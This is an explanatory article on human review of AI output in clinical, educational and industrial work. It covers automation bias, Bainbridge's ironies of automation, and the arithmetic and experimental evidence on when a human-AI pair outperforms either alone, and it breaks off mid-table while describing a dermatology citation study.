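# Human review of AI output in clinical, educational and industrial work: complementarity, oversight failures and the division of labour

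## The ways of dividing work between a person and a machine

In human review of AI output, an AI system produces a result and a person checks, corrects, approves or rejects it. Hospitals use it for scans and diagnoses, schools for marking and tutoring, and factories for inspection and process control. Psychologists began asking one of its central questions, which work should go to people and which to machines, in the middle of the twentieth century.

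In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, according to Lund University, software scored mammograms for the risk of cancer, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the examination. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image. Radiologists then decided whether to call the woman back for further tests.

The radiologist is the *reviewer*. *Routing* sends each case to the machine, to one person or to several by a rule fixed in advance, such as using the score to set the number of readers. A review is *machine-first* if the marks are on the screen from the start, and *human-first* if the radiologist commits to a judgement before seeing them.

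A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot shows *over-reliance*, which means following the machine when it is wrong. Dismissing a mark on a real tumour is *under-reliance*. Over-reliance has at least two sources. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the other evidence warrants, as when a radiologist studies the tissue but lets the mark outweigh it. Another is *complacency*, which means checking a machine less when it has usually been right, as when a radiologist hardly studies the tissue.

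Two rates measure a reviewer's reliance on AI output. Suppose there are 100 mammograms that a radiologist would misread alone and the software reads correctly. If she switches to the software's answer on 60 of them, her *adoption rate* is 60%, and the other 40 are cases of under-reliance. Suppose there are another 100 that she would read correctly alone and the software misreads. If she keeps her own answer on 80, her *retention rate* is 80%, and the other 20 are cases of over-reliance. Both rates depend on knowing what the reviewer thought before seeing the output. Human-first review records this, but in machine-first review a researcher has to estimate it from separate readings without the software.

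### Four arrangements

Most working systems follow one of four patterns, or a mixture of them. (A language model, in the table, is a program that generates text in response to text.)

| Arrangement | Clinic | School | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine drafts and the person approves | A language model drafts a discharge letter; the doctor edits and signs it | A program proposes a mark and comments for an essay; the teacher confirms or changes them | Design software generates a bracket for a given load; an engineer approves it |
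| The person judges first and the machine gives a second opinion | A radiologist reads a chest X-ray, then turns on the software's marks | A teacher marks an essay, then compares the mark with the program's | An inspector passes or fails a weld, then sees the software's reading of the same image |
| The machine sorts cases and people take some of them | Software scores mammograms; those with high scores get two readers | A program marks routine answers and sends unusual ones to an examiner | A camera system passes clearly sound parts and sends doubtful ones to an inspector |
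| The machine runs a process and a person watches | An insulin pump adjusts the dose; a nurse responds to its alarms | A tutoring program leads the exercise; the teacher follows the class on a dashboard | A control system holds a chemical plant at its settings; an operator watches the panel |

Drafting saves time because reading a letter is quicker than writing one. But the draft stands unless the reviewer objects, and omissions are hard to spot. A discharge letter that omits an allergy reads as smoothly as one that mentions it. Judging first avoids this problem, but the reviewer does all the work of an unaided judgement and more, so the arrangement can improve accuracy but cannot save labour. Sorting can save a great deal of labour because some cases get less human attention or none, but no reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes in the cases nobody sees. In the watching arrangement,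 the person does nothing most of the time but must act quickly when intervention is needed.

The screening clinic combines two arrangements, since the machine both sorts cases and adds marks that serve somewhat like a draft. Arrangements also change in practice. A teacher whose formal role is to approve draft grades is only monitoring the process if she confirms every grade after a glance.

### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

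The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared the abilities of people and machines for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The comparison, now usually called the Fitts list, has eleven entries. People did better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines did better at responding quickly and applying great force precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

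Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side performs it better. Fitts and colleagues qualified it by warning that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. In 1951 they listed perceiving patterns as a human strength, for example, but software can now read mammograms. By 1962 Fitts himself called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading", as quoted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

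Other critics objected to the comparison itself. Comparing a person with a machine requires describing the person's work in a machine's terms, and once the description is exact, an engineer can usually build something that does the work better. On this view, using the list eventually removes people from the system. Another objection is that a new machine also changes what the people around it do, beyond the function it takes over, and creates weaknesses that nobody planned for. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough description of what gets automated in practice, which it may well be. As a design method, it has an obvious gap because it treats the functions one at a time and doesn't include the work of checking.

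Fitts and colleagues did discuss checking in the 1951 report, but outside the list. They reasoned that people left inactive for long periods become bored and inattentive, and that someone who takes over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing shortly before. They therefore proposed that in general "machines should monitor humans", the reverse of the usual idea. Of the four arrangements, the machine's second opinion on a finished human judgement comes closest to this proposal.

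Half a century later, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treated automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between person and machine. It separated four types of function that a designer can automate to different levels: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The usual scale for decisions has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time. At the highest, the computer acts alone and ignores the person.

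In the screening clinic, the analysis and the decision about how many radiologists read the image are largely automatic, but people decide whether to recall the woman. The human-factors model describes this arrangement well, but it is less clear that it predicts how well people will perform. The process-control researchers Jamieson and Skraaning looked back on twenty years of realistic simulator studies and found human-factors models of little use for that purpose.

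### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument against leaving people to watch machines. It begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The main ones are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

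People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is more basic when the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator cannot follow its calculations in real time and has no better judgement to compare them with, so checking them becomes, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task".

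Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost skill by the time something goes wrong, when running the plant takes more skill than usual. The operator also knows less about the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this. Bainbridge also worried that the operators of the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire. The loss of unaided ability after a period of working with a machine is now called *deskilling*. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators seldom have to step in. She suggested a short period of manual control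 in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator.

Much of this was in the 1951 report, as de Winter and Dodou point out, including the pilot who relies on the autopilot and loses skill at flying by hand. How well it applies to reviewing AI output depends on how the work is arranged. It applies very well to the operator at the panel. But a radiologist makes a fresh judgement on every image, and a teacher given an essay and a proposed mark can spend ten minutes reading the essay. The "impossible task" is impossible mainly for reviewers who have neither time nor independent evidence. For those who have both, the remaining difficulty is that what they are looking for is rare.

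### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that contain what the reviewer is looking for, such as a cancer, a defect or a machine error. *Sensitivity* is the share of those cases that the reviewer catches, and *specificity* is the share of clear cases that the reviewer passes. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for the women whose screening used AI. In this group, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were missed at screening and found later. If these are the 19.5% of cancers that screening did not catch, about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer. For 10,000 women, that gives roughly the following.

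| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Passed | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The screening wrongly recalls only 1.5% of healthy women, but they make up seven in ten of the women recalled because so few women have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of one half, 98% of recalls would be correct. The table also shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure here, since the screening is correct for 98.4% of the women, while a radiologist who passed everyone without looking would be correct for 99.2%.

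The same arithmetic applies when a person checks a machine's work for errors. Suppose a program gives the wrong mark to 1% of essays, and a teacher checks 10,000 of them with the sensitivity and specificity in the table. The teacher catches about 80 of the 100 errors but overrules about 149 correct marks. Even if every caught error is corrected, the number of wrong marks rises from 100 to about 169. Review at this level of skill starts to reduce the number of wrong marks only once the program errs on nearly 2% of essays. The trade-off is different in cancer screening, because a missed cancer is far worse than a needless recall, but a school has no such reason to accept the extra errors.

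### Augmentation and complementarity

Whether review works depends on what the team's performance is compared with. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with the machine than without it. *Complementarity* is a stricter standard. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the conditions under which a team of people and AI outperforms either alone.

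Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75% of cases correctly, a program 88%, and the doctor with the program 82%. The doctor gains seven percentage points, which is augmentation, and this would look like a success in a study that compared doctors with and without the program. But the program alone would have diagnosed six more cases in every hundred correctly than the doctor using it. Such a result can still justify the arrangement, for instance where the law requires a doctor's decision, but it does not support the claim that the two do better together than either does alone. Many trials cannot test that claim because they never measure the machine's performance alone. The mammography trial, for example, compared screening with AI to screening without it.

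### Current models and older trials

Complementarity is harder to reach when the machine is better, and AI at the end of 2026 is much better than the systems tested in most published trials. The leading models reason at length before they answer, search the web and use other software. Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing examinations. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, recommending tests and managing cases. That model dates from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed it.

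Published trials lag behind model releases. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people published in February, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Such a lag is typical. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. The median for randomised trials was 21 months, and 62% of them tested a model family that its developer had discontinued.

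The gap seems to come from the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families still in development, randomised trials lagged no more than other designs. Only 22 randomised trials fell into that group, so slowness may still have some effect. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not specify which version.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers from medicine, law, coding, education and science, and scored the models tested on an index of general capability. The median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one available at the time, somewhat more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The shortfall was growing by about 4 points a year. Its size is less certain than its direction, because most papers do not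 give test dates. Among the 746 papers with a test date and an index score, the median shortfall was 3.5 points.

Old trials still have some value, because their findings about people, such as how readily they give up a correct answer, probably stay accurate longer than their figures for the machine's accuracy. But as models improve, errors become rarer in the output being reviewed, and a reviewer who improved a 2024 model's output may make a 2026 model's output worse, even with the same skill and care.

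## When a person and a machine together beat both alone

A reviewer who accepts the machine's answer whenever she agrees with it can improve or worsen the results only in cases where they disagree. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge the same 1,000 cases, and the right answers later become known.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
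| Person wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Alone, the doctor gets 800 right and the program 850. Now the doctor sees the program's answers and makes the final decision. The pair gets the 700 shared successes right and the 50 shared failures wrong. If her adoption rate is *a* and her retention rate is *b*, it also gets 150*a* of the cases where only the machine is right and 100*b* of those where only she is right. The pair's score is therefore

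700 + 150*a* + 100*b*.

With an adoption rate of 60% and a retention rate of 80%, the pair scores 700 + 90 + 80 = 870, more than either member alone. She would score 850 by always following the machine and 800 by always ignoring it. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would give 825 on average.

The pair beats the machine if 150*a* + 100*b* exceeds 150, or equivalently if 100*b* > 150(1 − *a*). The left side of the second inequality counts the machine errors that the doctor corrects, and the right side counts the correct machine answers that she rejects. The machine is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements, or 60%, so she must settle more than 60% of them correctly. If she settles only 56% correctly, the pair gets 840 right, ten fewer than the machine alone.

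### A stronger machine

Now replace the program with one that gets 950 cases right, and leave the doctor as she was.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The pair's score is 780 + 170*a* + 20*b*. Even if the doctor never gives up a correct answer (*b* = 1), her adoption rate (*a*) must exceed 150/170, or 88%, for the pair to beat the new program alone. At her old rates of *a* = 60% and *b* = 80%, the pair scores 898. That is 28 more than it scored with the weaker program, but 52 fewer than the new program scores alone, because she corrects 16 of the program's errors and rejects 68 of its correct answers.

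So a better machine can raise the pair's score but end complementarity, even though the doctor is no worse than before. She can now help in 20 cases, down from 100, and do harm in 170, up from 150.

In the ChatBench experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's response. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data. People got 61% right on their own and 85.1% with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they got 79.5% against the model's 78.7%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. People treated the two models in nearly the same way, so the difference between these results came mostly from the models. Kong and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's evidence about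 a quarter of the weight it deserved. But when they simulated a rule that weighed the person's and the AI's evidence better, accuracy with GPT-4o rose only to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone.

### Errors in common

What a person and a machine can achieve together depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each is. A doctor who gets 800 cases right and a program that gets 850 right may make errors on the same cases or on different ones. The table below varies only this overlap, holding both accuracies fixed, with an adoption rate of 60% and a retention rate of 80%.

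| Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the machine right | Pair's score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 200 | 890 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 120 | 170 | 878 | 970 |
| 50 | 100 | 150 | 870 | 950 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 850 | 900 |
| 150 | 0 | 50 | 830 | 850 |

If the errors were statistically independent, the doctor and the machine would both be wrong in 30 cases. In the original example they were both wrong in 50, a mild tendency to fail on the same cases, as one would expect if some cases are hard. In the bottom row the doctor is never right where the machine is wrong, so her review can only lower the score. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states the general result that, with both accuracies fixed, greater dependence between the errors leaves fewer machine errors for a person to correct and lowers the best possible gain. It adds that assistance can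 increase the overlap between the errors. People who see the AI's output may become more accurate where it is right and less accurate where it is wrong, so their overall accuracy can stay the same while they lose much of their value as a check.

The last column assumes a reviewer who always picks the better of the two answers. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proposes this reviewer's performance as the standard to beat, at least where the stakes are high. A reviewer who only chooses between two answers cannot beat it. With numerical estimates, a pair can, because they can settle on a value that neither proposed. For example, if a doctor predicts a hospital stay of ten days, a program predicts twenty and the patient stays fifteen, the average of the two predictions is more accurate than either.

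Overlap also makes it harder to weigh the machine's view correctly. In the model that Kong and colleagues built, the person and the machine each hold pieces of evidence, and λ is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Someone who weighed everything correctly would never do worse than the better partner. But someone who treats the machine's opinion as entirely new counts the shared evidence twice. If she ignores the overlap altogether and otherwise takes the machine's evidence at face value, the machine alone beats the pair once its evidence is more than

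(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ

times as informative as hers. For a person who is right 80% of the time, this works out as a machine accuracy of about 98% when a tenth of the machine's evidence is shared, 86% when half is, and 81% when nine-tenths is. At nine-tenths there is a lower limit too. A machine below about 77% makes her less accurate than she was alone, which leaves a range of some four percentage points in which the pair beats both.

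Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured how closely the errors in human forecasts match those of GPT-5, a 2025 model. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. The first figure probably overstates the similarity in reasoning, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to argue against the consensus or to correct for likely human mistakes. Only one prompt made the correlation negative, and only on the survey experiments.

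The sign of the error correlation matters in their theory because users rarely know how good a model is at their particular task. If the correlation is negative, a user who knows only that the model is somewhat informative can still combine its forecast with her own in a way guaranteed to improve on hers. With a positive correlation, that guarantee requires a better model, a less accurate user or both. The guarantee covers only augmentation, which is a weaker standard than complementarity. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports a proof that no method of combining the two achieves complementarity when the error correlation is above a critical value.

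### Human correction and algorithmic correction

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned the comparison of errors corrected and correct answers rejected into general conditions. For each case they record whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were right, writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong in that order. In a 101 case, for instance, the person was right, the machine was wrong and the final answer was right. They define two conditions:

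- *Human correction*: Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the final decision sides with the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
- *Algorithmic correction*: Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the final decision sides with the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

In the first example, with rates of 60% and 80%, both conditions hold. When the doctor and the machine disagree, the pair adopts the doctor's answer rightly 80 times and wrongly 60 times, and the machine's answer rightly 90 times and wrongly 20 times. If the pair always keeps an answer that both members gave, it beats both of them if and only if both conditions hold. When the machine is the more accurate member, only human correction needs to be checked, because it then implies algorithmic correction.

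Agreements do not always stand in practice, since a doctor may think again even after the machine has confirmed her view. Campagner and colleagues therefore give a version without that assumption. The pair beats the machine if

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001),

and it beats the person if

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001).

The right-hand side is the share of cases in which the person and the machine agree on the correct answer but the final decision is wrong, minus the share in which they agree on a wrong answer but the final decision is right.

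These conditions follow from counting, so no dataset could refute them. They help locate the point at which a human-machine pair fails. The three researchers applied them to seven clinical datasets, all from human-first review. The last two columns give the number of disagreements in which the final decision kept the clinician's answer.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Right answer kept (101) | Wrong answer kept (010) |
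|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
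| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinician and machine together beat either alone in the last three datasets, where the clinicians were more accurate than the machine. In the first four, the machine was more accurate and human correction failed, though only narrowly for the small bowel. Algorithmic correction held in all seven. The largest gain was on X-rays, but it rests on only 288 judgements. It occurred even though clinicians sometimes changed answers on which they and the machine had agreed, correcting ten wrong answers but replacing sixteen correct ones with wrong ones.

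Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four datasets a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine makes people less ready to step in. Their counts fit under-reliance better, with clinicians intervening too often. In those four datasets, the clinicians gave up at most about one in six of their own correct answers but rejected more than half of the machine's correct ones. In five of the seven datasets, including all four failures, the machine was a simulation, so its errors may not resemble those of a working product.

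### The no-free-lunch theorem

If people settle disagreements badly, a formula might do it for them. Suppose the doctor and the program each state a probability of disease and both are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the patients to whom either gives a 60% chance, 60% turn out to have the disease. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no will be less accurate than both partners in some settings, unless it in effect always follows the same partner. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following whichever partner is more confident.

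An invented group of 125 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 60% | 10 |
| 15 | 60% | 60% | 5 |
| 90 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. The doctor gives 25 patients a 60% chance of having the disease, and 15 of them have it. The doctor gives another 100 patients a 10% chance, and 10 of them have it. The same totals hold for the program. Each alone classifies 105 patients correctly. They disagree on 20 patients, all of whom have the disease. Averaging the two estimates and following the more confident one both give "no disease" for all 20, so the number of correct classifications falls to 95. The program's 10% is accurate across all the patients who receive it, but badly wrong for those to whom the doctor gives 60%. No one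 could detect this from the program's calibration record alone.

The example is contrived, and the theorem shows only that such settings exist, not that they are common. Peng and colleagues also describe an exception to the theorem. A calibrated partner who is completely certain is always safe to follow, so one side can make the decisions while the other overrides only the errors it is certain about. Some sports use machines this way for line calls. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because it may drop sharply once the other side's opinion is known.

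Independence also helps. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority of jurors does better than any one of them if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a machine will judge independently. A more practical approach is to learn from records of how the two behave together. In the example, such records would show that patients always have the disease when the person and the machine disagree, and usually don't when both give 60%. A rule based on those two facts classifies 120 of the 125 patients correctly.

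A human reviewer can also look at the patient again, which no formula of this kind can do. The theorem covers only rules based solely on the stated probabilities. Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on the details of the case, so their conditions can hold where a fixed formula offers no guarantee.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of the evidence up to 2023. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with 370 separate comparisons. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of the two partners alone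 (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity.

The averages conceal large differences.

| Comparison with the better partner | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Person more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on 34 comparisons and could be zero, although it differs reliably from the loss on decision tasks. There is much stronger evidence that the result depends on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In one experiment in the collection, which used the same interface for several tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

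Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This may be true, but the same split can arise without any difference in that skill. Suppose a reviewer adopts 40% of the machine's correct answers when she is wrong, and keeps 80% of her own correct answers when the machine is wrong. In the first example, where the machine is stronger, the pair gets 840 right, below the machine's 850. If the two accuracies are exchanged, so that she gets 850 alone and the machine 800, the same habits give the pair 700 + 40 + 120 = 860, which beats both. A reviewer who favours her own answers loses much less by it when she is the more accurate of the two.

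The papers behind these results appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before language models came into wide use, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. These conditions differ from those of a radiologist who has used the same software for a year. Only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In nearly all the others, both made a complete judgement and the person made the final decision.

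Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the figures. The agents run on a schedule to add new studies. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

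The figure for complementarity rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because the rest did not include the AI's performance alone. The checks on the AI agents were also small, at 30 papers for each stage. Still, the results agree in direction across two largely separate bodies of research, one mostly on older classifiers and the other on generative models. The update also found better results, against both standards, where people and the AI divided the work, for instance by taking different subtasks. That fits the arithmetic, since a person who never reviews the machine's part cannot reject its correct answers. But the studies differed in many other ways, and the update treats the link as a hypothesis to test in new experiments.

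### Beyond accuracy

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that complementarity is too narrow a test of whether an arrangement is worth having. Because the test is purely relative, two poor judges pass if they are slightly less poor together, but no pair that includes a perfect machine can pass, even though deferring to that machine would be entirely reliable. The test also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort spent on it, and a better average can hide worse results for some groups of patients. Complementarity can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the program about the patient in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues would keep it as one piece of evidence that an arrangement is reliable, alongside its cost, its fairness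 and how well it survives a change of software.

Vaccaro and colleagues note in the 2024 review that people may be worth keeping in a process, even if they lower its average accuracy, when they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. In the example with the stronger machine, the doctor corrected 16 of the program's errors and rejected 68 of its correct answers. Her review therefore does more good than harm if the average error she corrects is more than 4.25 times as serious as the average error she introduces. Errors could easily differ that much in cancer screening, but not in essay marking.

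## How reviewers weigh a suggestion they can see

Adoption and retention rates describe how a reviewer settled her disagreements with the machine, but not why she changed her mind in some cases and not others. She forms an impression of the case, sees the machine's suggestion, weighs the two and reaches a final answer. In machine-first review, the suggestion may shape her impression of the case.

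Suppose a doctor has to choose between diagnoses A and B, and a program picks the right one in 80% of such cases. If its errors are unrelated to hers, she should give its answer odds of four to one. With one patient she is 60% sure of A, or three to two, and the program picks B. Multiplying the odds gives eight to three in favour of B, so she switches. With another patient she is 90% sure of A, or nine to one, and the program again picks B. The combined odds are nine to four in favour of A, so she keeps her answer. If the first patient has A and the second has B, she has over-relied on the program with the first and under-relied on it with the second, though she gave its answer the same weight both times.

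That weight was also correct. Whether a decision counts as over-reliance or under-reliance depends on how the case turns out, so even a perfect reasoner will show some of each. If the doctor had given the program a weight of ten to one, she would have got the second patient right, but she would also have given up correct answers she was 90% sure of for other patients. Trusting the program more in every case reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. To reduce both, she needs a better idea of which suggestions are wrong.

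### Counting the same evidence twice

The doctor's calculation follows Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Real reviewers may depart from it, and a formula with two adjustable weights can describe how:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the machine's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the machine gives this output when the disease is present than when it is absent. In the Bayesian benchmark, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the reviewer judges the strength of the machine's evidence given what she already knows. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured two departures from this benchmark. One is *automation neglect*, in which the reviewer gives the machine's evidence too little weight relative to her own (*b* < *d*).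 The other is *signal dependence neglect*, in which she counts shared evidence twice, as described in the previous section.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose one patient in ten has a lung disease. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 40%. A program analyses the same X-ray and gives 30%. On its own, the program's estimate is evidence of disease, because it is three times the usual rate. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. If the radiologist multiplies her own odds of 2:3 by this factor, she arrives at 72%, far above both estimates, because she has counted the same patch twice. A sensible combined estimate would be around 35%.

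The table repeats the calculation for a program that gives 2% for the same patient. Its last column uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for real radiologists, *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88.

| Radiologist alone | Program | Correct combination (assumed) | Full weight, overlap ignored | Estimated weights, overlap ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 35% | 72% | 50% |
| 40% | 2% | 10% | 11% | 31% |

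With the estimated weights, the radiologist's assessment moves in the wrong direction when the program's prediction is uncertain, and in the right direction but too little when the prediction is confident. Giving the program little weight limits the error from double counting but also underuses its most useful predictions.

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford's hospitals. They worked with or without predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They gave a probability for each abnormality and recommended whether to follow it up. Agarwal and colleagues judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. To estimate the weights, they used data from 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays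 both with and without the predictions. About half of these radiologists waited at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, so that they would not remember the predictions.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates about 18% closer to the program's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the program predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and fell when its prediction was in the middle of the range. The clinical history, which the program had not used, improved their estimates by about 4%.

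Automation neglect cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, so seeing it should never make her worse on average. Double counting can push her the wrong way, and the only tested model that reproduced the losses on uncertain predictions included both errors. Fear of liability does not fit the results. It might lead radiologists to raise their estimates after a warning but never lower them, yet they did lower them when the program was confident that nothing was wrong. The experimenters planned the comparison of accuracy in advance but not the model of belief updating, so the explanation based on the two errors is less secure than the finding that accuracy stayed flat.

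A reviewer may give a machine's suggestion too little weight because she overrates her own evidence or because she underrates the machine's. Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), attributed the radiologists' behaviour almost entirely to undervaluing the AI. In a separate experiment, human fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Figures on the machine's accuracy might therefore help the radiologists but would do little for a reviewer who overrates her own evidence. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on belief updating, also found automation neglect.

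Double counting can do harm even when the person and the machine agree. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who treats every agreement as independent corroboration becomes overconfident. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar result, in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, an effect known as *false confirmation*. Time pressure weakened the effect. Adoption and retention rates don't measure this kind of harm because they count only disagreements.

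### Citations and the doctors who read them

A reviewer who can inspect the evidence behind a suggestion should be able to judge it better. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each took 16 multiple-choice questions, without being told that some of CORA's answers were wrong. They answered alone, saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

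Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts also let readers calculate how CORA performed alone.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
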